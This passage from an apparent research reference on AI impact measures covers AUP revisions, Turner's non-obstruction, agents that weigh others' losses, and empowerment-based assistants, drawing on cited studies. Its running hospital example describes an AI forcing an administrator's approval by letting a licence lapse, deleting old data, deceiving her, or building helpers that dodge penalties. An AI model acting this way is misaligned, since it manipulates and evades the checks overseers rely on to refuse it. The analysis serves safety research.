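Rollouts close the largest gap. They effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the AI creates the helper, as noted in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The measure then compares futures with and without the helper, so a penalty defined by the state of the world detects what the helper does. A penalty on the AI's own abilities still has the weaknesses in the right-hand column of the table.

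A reply in the same discussion suggests choosing auxiliary goals that a helper is bound to affect, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one that existed before the helper did. If the AI does nothing, an otherwise static world stays in that state, but a helper soon changes it, so the measure penalizes the AI for creating one. Designers don't have to define what a helper is. A commenter objects that this penalty must also be larger than the penalty for the AI's other useful plans. An intelligent helper can control its effects very finely, so building one may still be the least penalized way to get anything done. The suggestion also assumes an otherwise static world. A hospital changes every minute with or without a helper, so the AI would earn the reward in both rollouts.

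Designers might instead add the helper's abilities to the AI's. Armstrong objects that they would then have to define what counts as a helper and what it could have done. For example, the AI might set a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder can't turn towards the red button because of its momentum, and a robot with fixed programming can't because of its code. He sees no clear line between the two, and it makes no sense to measure what the boulder could have chosen.

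Turner's main reply, a revision of AUP for very capable agents, replaces the auxiliary goals with the AI's own task. He was concerned about a device that detects when the AI is pursuing an auxiliary goal and holds it back, much like Armstrong's helper. An AI can't become better at its task while remaining no better at that same task, so a device of this kind has nothing to separate. After several corrections, Turner's penalty is

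λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

V is the most reward the AI could get on its task from a given state, s′ is the state after the action, s″ is the state after doing nothing, and E is the expected value. The numerator is how much the action increases the AI's ability to get future reward, compared with waiting. It excludes decreases in that ability and immediate reward. The denominator is what the AI loses by waiting one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from shrinking when each action changes the AI's ability only slightly. In the gridworld with the off switch, the agent under this penalty disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less. Under the one-step version with ordinary auxiliary goals, it did so for any λ up to 1.

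In the hospital example, the revised penalty applies to winning approval by any means. Suppose Lapse and honestly building a much better system each take one step, and the hospital goes live on the following step for a reward of 1. Either move raises V from γ to 1, and the loss from waiting is γ − γ². The penalty is λ/γ in both cases, or about 1.01λ with γ = 0.99. Draft incurs no penalty because the administrator still refuses. Letting the licence run out by doing nothing also incurs no penalty.

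The AI can also use a helper to get around the revised penalty. Armstrong pointed out that the penalty is still zero whenever the AI does nothing, so the AI only has to avoid a penalty while building the helper. It can program the helper to hold the AI back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work immediately if construction finishes a turn late. At each step, continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty's numerator is zero. Turner broadly agreed that an AI can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions. He expected a better design to solve the problem, as earlier redesigns had solved others, but he thought its persistence through so many changes suggested it was harder.

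Krakovna objected to the revision for a different reason. Suppose an AI in a laboratory earns its reward by designing viruses. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because reading them would improve its ability to design viruses, but not from letting a virus escape, unless the resulting pandemic also improved that ability. Turner agreed that the revised penalty didn't suit ordinary side effects, but defended it as a way to address power-seeking. Lapse is closer to an ordinary side effect, because the AI gains one approval from it and no general power.

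*Towards a New Impact Measure* contains another safeguard called intent verification. It heavily penalizes any action that doesn't advance the AI's task more than doing nothing would, on the theory that such actions serve only to reduce the penalty. This might catch the code that makes the helper hold back, since that code contributes nothing to the task, but not the cancelled renewal, which brings the new system closer to going live.

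For an overseer, the most useful repair is to combine the inaction baseline with the evaluator suggested earlier, which directly estimates the value of refusing. With this reference's numbers, the evaluator's estimate falls from 10 to 5 whether the AI cancels the renewal, takes over the job and neglects it, or leaves the lapse to a helper. It falls from 10 to 6 after the four small losses. The baseline has to date from before the takeover, and the measure has to predict how the hospital would have developed since then without the AI's actions. This takes only modest extrapolation after a week, but it is mostly guesswork after three years, when staff, suppliers and prices have changed, and the AI may be the only party with enough data to attempt it.

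## Non-obstruction: comparing the overseer with and without the AI

In 2020, a year after publishing AUP with his co-authors, Turner described a test based on the human's abilities instead of the AI's. An AI passes if switching it on leaves the human able to do at least as well as she could have with it off, for every goal in a chosen set. He called this property non-obstruction. In the hospital example, the test compares what the administrator ends up with after the AI's preparation with what she would have had without the AI. Anything that makes refusing worse for her can therefore count against the AI.

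### One inequality for each goal

Turner sets up the problem as a game in which the human first decides whether to switch the AI on. A goal P assigns a payoff to each way the game can end, and S is the set of goals she might have. Her policy, pol(P), is what she would do if P were her goal. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S

V_P(on) is her expected payoff, judged by P, when she follows pol(P) and the AI follows its own policy. V_P(off) is her expected payoff if she leaves the AI off. Turner calls both her attainable utility for P.

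In Turner's smallest example, a human with the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses, and it can also produce pancakes. An AI that always makes pancakes obstructs everyone who would rather have donuts or dogs, and one that always picks dogs obstructs everyone who would rather have donuts. Only the human knows her goal, so the AI's single policy can't depend on it directly. Her own policy does, so the AI can avoid obstructing her across a wide range of goals by leaving her some control over the outcome. Turner wants the range to be wide because designers don't know exactly what people want.

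The human's policy includes her limitations. A paperclip-making superintelligence would obstruct almost any goal an ordinary person might have, but perhaps not the goals of a person more intelligent than it. Using her policy also lets the test cover manipulation without defining it. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she originally wanted, the AI has obstructed most of her possible preferences. Suppose the hospital AI falsely convinces the administrator that the old system is about to fail. She approves the new one and gets 7, although refusing would still have given her 10. The AI fails the test by 3, even though it hasn't touched her fallback.

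AUP depends on what the AI could achieve if it adopted some other goal, while non-obstruction depends on what the human could achieve with the AI following its actual policy. In the case of the encrypted archive, AUP barely penalizes an AI that keeps the only key, but under non-obstruction the AI fails if it wouldn't open the archive for the administrator and passes if it gives her the key.

### Two administrators

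The next table applies the test to the five moves, and to the honest alternative to Bundle, for two possible administrators. The first, from the original example, prefers the old system but would accept a good enough replacement. The second wants to keep the old system for its own sake, so any new system is worth only 2 to her. With the AI off, both keep the old system and get 10. All the numbers were made up for this reference.

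| Move | First administrator gets | Result | Second administrator gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | Passes | 10 | Passes |
| Freeze | 9 | Fails by 1 | 9 | Fails by 1 |
| Lapse | 7 | Fails by 3 | 5 | Fails by 5 |
| Delete | 7 | Fails by 3 | 2 | Fails by 8 |
| Bundle | 11 | Passes | 5 | Fails by 5 |
| Bundle without the lapse | 11 | Passes | 10 | Passes |

After the preparation, the first administrator takes the better of refusing and approving, so the AI passes if that option is worth at least r₀, what refusing was originally worth to her. Agenda-forcing always leaves her with less than r₀, so it always fails.

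The test doesn't measure how far the value of refusing has fallen below that of approving. Lapse and Delete both fail by 3 for the first administrator because she approves after either one. The difference between an expensive fallback and none at all affects only the second administrator, who still wants to refuse.

Whether Bundle passes depends on which goals are in S. If S contains only the first administrator's goal, Bundle passes, because her best outcome has risen from 10 to 11. If S also contains the second administrator's goal, Bundle fails while the honest alternative still passes. A hospital that employs only the first administrator has a reason to include both goals, since she may be wrong about the new system and need her fallback.

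A badly chosen S can also give the wrong result for the simpler moves. Lapse passes if S contains only the goal of someone who preferred the new system from the start, because she never needed the fallback. Draft fails if S includes the goal of a privacy officer who wants nobody to copy patient records. Turner leaves out goals he considers silly, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which every AI obstructs. But the privacy officer's goal isn't silly, so someone has to decide whether to include it.

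Non-obstruction requires designers to foresee less than AUP's auxiliary goals do. They don't need a special goal that combines the old system with its licence fee, as long as the administrator's payoff covers everything she cares about, including money. But they need a good model of what she cares about, and impact measures were partly meant to remove that need.

### Which world without the AI?

The baseline stays fixed once the AI is on, so the earlier methods of avoiding a penalty don't work here. Whether the AI neglects the renewals it took over or wears down the old system in four small steps, the administrator approves and gets 7. That is 3 less than she would get without the AI, so the AI fails in both cases. A helper's actions count as much as the AI's own, because only the administrator's outcome matters.

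Turner adds that, technically, the condition should also hold at every later point in the game. But if "off" then means switching the AI off at that later point, the comparison misses earlier losses, such as a licence that lapsed the day before. The stepwise baseline has the same problem.

Another problem, raised by a commenter on Turner's proposal, is that someone whose AI fails to start will probably reboot it or start a similar one, so the world with this AI off may look almost the same as the world with it on. Suppose the hospital administrator would otherwise have bought a rival product that also lets licences lapse. V(off) is then 7, so Lapse passes.

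Turner replied that the comparison needs some common sense. He suggested asking what people could achieve through their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. He later gave the example of a series of AIs that each try to make people click on advertisements. Each AI leaves people slightly less able to pursue their goals, until adding another makes little difference. Comparing the situations with and without the latest AI would then show almost no harm, so Turner proposes comparing with the situation before the first one.

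This answer seems right for the hospital too, but it requires somebody to choose the baseline, and people may disagree about it much as they do about entitlements.

### Small losses and human mistakes

Read strictly, the inequality rules out Freeze because of a single point. Sometimes the information gained from a test makes up for the value lost by running it. In this reference's illustration, suppose the first administrator thinks the new system is equally likely to be worth 2 or 12, an average of 7. Without a test, she refuses and gets 10. With a test, refusing is worth only 9, but she learns the system's worth before deciding, so she gets 12 half the time and 9 the other half. Her average is 10.5, so the test satisfies the inequality for her. The second administrator would refuse whatever the result, so she loses a point. If her goal is in S, the test violates the inequality.

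The most detailed criticism of Turner's proposal concerns this strictness. The rule rejects an AI that makes the outcome worse by 1 for one goal and better by 10 for every other goal, but accepts an AI that improves the outcome by 1 for one goal and changes nothing for the rest. The critic thought that choosing between AIs this way was likely to cause problems.

He also gave a case in which the rule would stop an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but only 40 percent as good as it could be for P. An AI knows a plan that is 99 percent as good for Q and much better for P. If telling them would make them switch, it would lower what they attain for Q, so the rule forbids the AI to tell them. He added that if people would mistakenly pursue one narrow goal without the AI, the AI might even have to protect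 that result with steps they couldn't reverse and would later regret.

Turner and the critic agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve at least 98 percent of what the human could have attained for each goal. The critic thought this would give humanity a few thousand years to reflect before committing to anything, but he had no rule for setting the margin in other cases.

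In the hospital, Freeze leaves the administrator with 9 of her original 10 points, so it needs a margin of 10 percent. The same margin would allow an AI to take a point from her and give nothing in return. How often the hospital resets the baseline also matters. If each new version of the AI may leave her with 10 percent less than the version before it did, seven versions can take more than half of what she had. With a margin of 2 percent, it would take 35 versions to do that.

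Turner and the critic disagreed more about the human's policy. The critic argued that people can make catastrophic mistakes even when they try their best. If the calculation assumes a very competent human, an AI can pass by arranging a world that is good only for someone who never makes mistakes. For example, the hospital AI might preserve the right to renew the licence at the old price, but only in a clause on page 400 of a contract. A perfect administrator would find the clause and keep her 10, but the real one would miss it. If the calculation assumes a fallible human, the baseline includes the mistakes she would make with the AI off, which brings back the problem of an AI that has to protect the results of a mistake.

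Turner answered that he had meant non-obstruction to explain why people would want a corrigible AI, not to be a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it with Kepler's laws, which help people understand orbits but aren't a plan for reaching the moon. He agreed that nobody could properly compute what a human would do for every possible goal. His critic still thought that such a condition would rule out desirable behaviour in practice.

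Non-obstruction fits Lapse well as an explanation. Turner says an AI isn't corrigible enough if merely switching it on means people must lose a lot to get what they wanted. After Lapse, the administrator can still say no and the AI will obey her, but that isn't enough by this standard. Applying the test means predicting what she would do in two worlds, at least one of which will never exist. This may be manageable for a single decision, since the hospital can record what refusing is worth before the AI starts work. Over longer periods, the test has the same uncertainty as the inaction baseline for each goal in S.

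### Agents that count other people's losses

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built agents whose rewards come fairly close to this test. In their basic setting, one agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it has left behind. It doesn't need to know who the others are or what they want. Its designers give it a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V), and V(s) is how well someone can expect to do from state s. If the agent starts in s₀ and finishes in s′, its last reward is

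α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

Here r₁ is the agent's reward for its own task. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own reward and other people's prospects, respectively. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start but gains nothing by leaving them better off.

Unlike non-obstruction, this formula averages over possible goals, so it penalizes a loss on an unlikely goal only slightly, and a large enough task reward can outweigh any loss. It also differs in using the starting state as the baseline, which brings back the incentive to interfere with changes that other people make.

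In the hospital example, suppose α₁ is 1, the AI earns 1 if the hospital goes live, and there is no discounting. This departs slightly from the two-stage setting, because the AI collects its reward only after the administrator decides. By this reference's arithmetic, doing nothing then gives the AI 10α₂ and Lapse gives it 1 + 7α₂, so any α₂ above 1/3 prevents Lapse. There is no upper limit on α₂, because Draft and the honest alternative leave the administrator no worse off. AUP left only a narrow range of suitable weights, even with the right auxiliary goals.

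Bundle remains a problem. The first administrator finishes above her starting value, so Bundle gives the AI 1 + 10α₂, the same as the honest alternative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. If the AI assigns a 10 percent probability to the second administrator's goal, the average for Bundle falls from 10 to 9.5. The AI then prefers the honest alternative, unless renewing the licence costs it more than 0.5α₂.

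Their main experiments used a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There was only one key. In the first experiment, the second agent started after the first had left, and the first agent's reward included the second's expected return without the minimum, so the first gained by helping. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second couldn't make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returned the key on its way out. With a larger one, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door the second agent would enter by. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α₂.

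In another version both agents acted at the same time. The first agent received its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward at each step:

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so its behaviour changes when the weight on the second agent's points is 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key first. These results are encouraging for cases where an AI would do a lot of damage for a small convenience. Lapse is a harder case because the AI gains its whole task reward from it.

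A smaller example shows how concern for one person can restrict another. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 each time someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, the first agent goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

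The researchers illustrated the version of the formula that uses the minimum in only one of their worlds. Several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each has to walk to wherever the last one left it. An agent rewarded for the others' average return moves the doll closer to most of them. One rewarded for the worst-off agent's return moves it to shorten the longest walk. An agent using the minimum leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. Many agents would have gained from the move, so this is the strictness that Turner's critic objected to.

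None of these worlds contains anyone whose approval the agent needs. The others also follow fixed policies, and the designers supply the information about what they want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't try to solve how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, though they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent may avoid finishing its task so that it never has to account for the harm it has done. They prove that it will finish if finishing is always possible, every step gives it a negative reward and rewards aren't discounted.

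Their experiments therefore show how an agent behaves when it already knows what others stand to lose, but not that it could find this out. If the hospital AI's estimate of the administrator's values left out the licence fee, V would stay at 10 after Lapse, and the AI would not be penalized for letting the licence run out.

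## Empowerment: whether the overseer's answer still changes the outcome

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Unlike non-obstruction and the agents that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built, it doesn't need an estimate of what the administrator wants. After Delete, her empowerment is zero because the outcome no longer depends on her answer. After Lapse, the outcome still depends on her answer, but the standard definition doesn't count what she would now lose by refusing.

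### How many bits a yes or no carries

Empowerment comes from research on how animals and robots might adapt without a separate goal for every situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, observed that sugar is useful to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person for much the same reason: each brings more options. To measure these options on one scale, they treated an agent's actions as a message and calculated how much of it could reach the agent's sensors.

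The calculation starts from mutual information, the average number of bits that an outcome S reveals about an action A:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂( p(s|a) / p(s) )

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, p(s|a) is the probability of outcome s after action a, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The action can also be a sequence of actions. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a), which communication engineers call the channel capacity. The p(a) that gives this maximum need not resemble how the agent behaves. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the definition concerns potential actions rather than actual ones.

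If the result of every action is certain, the capacity is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In this reference's hospital illustration, the overseer's yes leads to the new system and a no leads to the old one, so the capacity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after Draft, Freeze, Lapse and Bundle. After Delete, both answers lead to the new system, so the capacity is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

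A refusal that works only some of the time gives a capacity between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose the supplier agrees to reinstate a lapsed licence in half of all cases, and otherwise the hospital has to move to the new system even though the administrator said no. The capacity is then log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. So the measure reflects how reliable a refusal is, but not what it costs. If reinstatement is certain, she has 1 bit whether it costs 5 or 500. Klyubin and colleagues mention the costs of actions only as a separate criterion that somebody might add.

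Over a longer horizon, the measure reflects part of the price, because money keeps options open. Suppose the hospital can use the 5 in four ways, one of which is to save it. With a valid licence, the administrator's decisions can lead to eight end states, four with each system, for a capacity of 3 bits. After Lapse, keeping the old system uses up the money, so only five end states remain and the capacity falls to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Draft leaves the capacity at 3 bits, so the measure correctly distinguishes the two moves in this case. But the size of the loss depends on how many ways the hospital could use the 5, not on how much the administrator minds paying it. A refusal that required two hundred hours of overtime from the nurses might not eliminate any end states.

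Klyubin and colleagues also count only the effects that an agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon may notice that someone can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the person's empowerment if she never perceives the result. An overseer who is being deceived can therefore still count as empowered. If the administrator refused the new system, and the AI showed her the old system's screens while the new system stored the records, she would still see a different result for each answer and score 1 bit, even though the new system stored the records either way. Later work on AI assistants mostly uses the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings.

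### What she usually answers

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when she behaves as she actually does, with no maximum over other ways of behaving. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use it because an assistant can only collect data on how people do behave. When yes and no lead to different outcomes for certain, and the administrator approves with probability p, her answer carries

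−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

Suppose the overseer approves about half of the AI's proposals, so each answer carries 1 bit. Then the AI starts arranging a lapse before every request, and she approves 95 percent of the time. Her answer now carries about 0.29 bits, so effective empowerment falls under this pressure, whereas channel capacity did not. But effective empowerment would fall just as far if the AI built test copies good enough to convince her 95 percent of the time, because the formula includes how often she approves but not why.

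The original example is even harder for the measure because the administrator was predictable from the start. She preferred the old system by 3 points and would nearly always have refused. Assume she usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, approving with probability 1/(1 + eʳ⁻ᵃ), where r is the value of refusing and a is the value of approving. Myers and colleagues use this kind of model, called Boltzmann rationality, in their theory, but the figures below are this reference's own.

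| Move | Refusing / approving is worth | Chance she approves | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 10 / 7 | 5% | 1 | 0.28 |
| Draft | 10 / 9 | 27% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Freeze | 9 / 8 | 27% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Lapse, fee of 3 | 7 / 7 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lapse, fee of 5 | 5 / 7 | 88% | 1 | 0.53 |
| Delete | impossible / 7 | Her answer has no effect | 0 | 0 |
| Bundle | 5 / 11 | 99.8% | 1 | 0.02 |
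| Bundle without the lapse | 10 / 11 | 73% | 1 | 0.84 |

Lapse raises the administrator's effective empowerment from 0.28 to 0.53, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply to it. An AI that maximized this score would do best with a lapse whose fee is exactly 3. Refusing and approving would then be equally good for her, so she could decide by coin toss and her answer would be as informative as a yes or no can be, but she would have lost 3 points. Freeze gets the same score as the honest alternative to Bundle, although Freeze leaves her worse off and the honest alternative leaves her better off.

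### Assistants that don't guess the goal

Empowerment appealed to designers of assistants for a different reason. An assistant that guesses what someone wants may guess wrong, whereas one that gives her more control can help without guessing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on the reward

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the AI's estimate of the human's empowerment, and c is the weight on it.

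Du and colleagues' first test was a gridworld in which heavy blocks trap a simulated human. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the square the human is trying to reach. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. They compared this assistant with ones that infer the goal from the human's movements, across 100 trials each. The step counts below leave out failed trials.

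| Assistant | Human starts in a corner | Human starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases the human's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

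When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the square the human wanted. The human then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant was slower but never got stuck.

They then tested people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site with three thrusters. An AI copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Empowerment itself took too long to compute, so they gave the copilot a bonus for the variance in where ten random simulations ended up. Twenty participants landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent of the time with one that lacked the bonus. They also reported more control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this evidence is weak because the difference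 was no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions.

The result depended on keeping the weight c small. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept every landing site available but meant the lander never landed. In the hospital, an AI with a strong empowerment reward would likewise have a reason to stop the administrator from ever making a binding decision, because once she has decided, her answer no longer changes which system runs. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the same risk with the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places after having a child. Nobody wants an assistant that prevents them from having children for that reason.

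Myers and colleagues designed Empowerment via Successor Representations to make the approach work in larger environments. The method trains one neural network to estimate which future states are likely given what the human and the assistant have just done, and another to do the same without the human's action as an input. If the first network predicts the future much better than the second, the human's action made a difference, and the assistant gets a larger reward.

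In Overcooked, a game about two cooks who share a kitchen, they paired each assistant with a simulated human that imitated recorded human play:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

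The earlier empowerment method did no better than random moves, and did far worse in two of the kitchens, so performance depends heavily on the choice of estimator. In one recorded game, the new assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. An overseer would want this behaviour from a helper, but Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people.

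They also proved a link between empowerment and what people get out of it. If J is the human's average reward and β measures how reliably she picks better actions, then for a long enough horizon

J ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The average is over all possible reward functions, with every way of spreading reward across states equally likely, and the proof assumes that the human and assistant can reach every state. The guarantee doesn't cover an individual administrator who cares about one particular system. Since the inequality only sets a minimum, her own reward can also fall while her empowerment rises, as it does with the fee of 3.

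### Filling in the predictable answer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea by training language models to suggest computer code. At each turn the programmer has to accept or reject the suggestion, and then she types something herself. Having to accept or reject what the AI proposes makes this setting much closer to the hospital's.

Ellis and colleagues reason that a programmer has little influence over a program when she types predictable text, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. The mutual information between what she types and what follows can't exceed the entropy of what she types, which measures how unpredictable it is. They estimate that unpredictability with a language model. They take a program somebody has already written, cut it at a random point, and train the assistant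 on the longest continuation whose total probability under the model stays above 2⁻ᶯ. In their simulations η = 0.32, which sets the threshold at about 80 percent. The method needs no ratings from people.

In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192 percent higher with the trained assistants than with an assistant trained on continuations of ordinary length. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, which probably made its next words easier to predict. But the method still had the best success rate when a different model played the programmer.

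Eighteen people then tried the assistant alongside an untrained version whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, against 6.2 percent for the untrained version, and deleted fewer characters afterwards. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long (44 characters against 82), so some participants may have liked being interrupted less. The study set η to 4, which is a loose standard for "predictable" because it allows continuations to which the model assigns a probability of only 6 percent.

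Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could work out when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. This works for boilerplate code but is a poor rule for approvals. In the table above, the administrator approves 88 percent of the time after Lapse, so an assistant with the 80 percent threshold would count her approval as predictable and could fill it in. Pressure would make her answer easy to predict, and the assistant would then not ask her because it could predict the answer. The version Ellis and colleagues published doesn't go this far, because the programmer still reviews every suggestion.

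### One option in place of another

Krakovna and colleagues considered basing an impact penalty on empowerment but had two doubts. An AI that maximizes its own empowerment would interfere with other people's irreversible actions, as in the sushi experiment. A penalty on empowerment lost relative to a baseline might avoid that, but empowerment doesn't change if one reachable state replaces another. If the agent destroyed the sushi on the conveyor belt and put a vase there, it might have as many options as before and receive no penalty.

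This undermines the one clear success so far, Delete. Suppose the AI erases the old data and then offers the administrator two versions of the new system. Her answer again selects between two outcomes and carries 1 bit, as it did when one of them was the system she wanted. With sixteen colour schemes, it carries 4 bits. Using the longer horizon doesn't prevent this either. If the new system comes with just two colour schemes, the five end states left after Lapse become nine, and her capacity is 3.17 bits, more than the 3 bits she had with a valid licence. Relative reachability does count these losses, because new options don't offset them.

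Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the problem can be arbitrarily severe. They construct cases in which an AI that maximizes a person's empowerment could offer her an interface that lets her reach every goal she might have, but instead chooses one that gives her vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal she could have.

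An obvious repair is to count only the influence that reflects what she wants, by asking how much an observer could learn about her goal from what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this goal revelation and show that it can never exceed empowerment. Colour schemes no longer raise the score unless her goals concern colours. But goal revelation can be just as high when every goal leads to the wrong result. Suppose the AI installs the new system whenever the administrator refuses and keeps the old one whenever she approves. An observer who knew about the switch could infer her wishes perfectly from the outcome, even though she would never get them. To guarantee that people get what they want, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn to measures of which goals a person can attain. They also compared the three kinds of measure in random environments that excluded both flaws. The scores were correlated,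 but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### When the AI works for somebody else

In each of these experiments, the AI helped one human and measured that same human's influence. An overseer is often someone other than the person the AI helps. For example, a hospital might assign the AI to a project manager who wants the new system, while the administrator still has to approve it.

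Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this arrangement with an assistant, a user it helps and a bystander it doesn't. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving less weight to later steps, and call the total J. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant) > 0

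They argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss this kind of loss, because a state may stay accessible only through what other agents do. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the encrypted archive, the AI restores the old records half the time, regardless of what the administrator says. Relative reachability still registers almost no loss, but her answer carries 0 bits of information about the outcome. If the AI instead restored the records whenever she refused, her answer would carry 1 bit. On this point empowerment is the better measure for an overseer, since it depends on whether the AI responds to her, not on what the AI could do.

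Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the bystander is disempowered. They define a trade-off as an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often, in total, the trained assistant chooses trade-offs than the reference assistant does, and let ε be the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander loses empowerment whenever ηδ > ε. For example, with η = 2, δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1 bits. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. In practice, it means that the harm depends on how often an assistant chooses trade-offs, not merely on whether they exist.

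To test this, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each assistant in two ways. These are the shares of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
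|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant could do the most. An assistant trained on the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander as noise in the user's way. The empowerment assistant already calculated its reward assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

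The hospital administrator's refusal is a disturbance of this kind. An AI that has inferred that the project manager wants to go live has a strong reason to prevent that refusal. Delete corresponds to freezing the bystander in Disempower-Grid. The grid has no counterpart to Lapse, which would be a case where the bystander can still move but has to give something up.

The percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is outside the grid, because the layout generator deliberately boxes in the user and people on 25 squares easily get in each other's way. They also depend on the comparison with a reference assistant that moves at random. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. A random assistant would have moved it sooner or later, so the bystander did worse with the trained one. An idle assistant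 would also have left the box there, so a comparison with inaction would show no harm. As with the unrenewed licence, whether a failure to act counts as harm depends on the baseline, and here it does count under the random baseline.

The estimator behind these numbers is also cruder than the definition. It tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random until three steps have passed. The estimate therefore reflects a box the assistant has already put in the way, but not the assistant's readiness to block whichever way the bystander turns. Empowerment's advantage over reachability measures came from taking the assistant's real behaviour into account, so this estimator loses much of that advantage.

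Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with equal weight. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goals. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and did not significantly change it in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They note that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights, and that an assistant may not know what actions every bystander can take.

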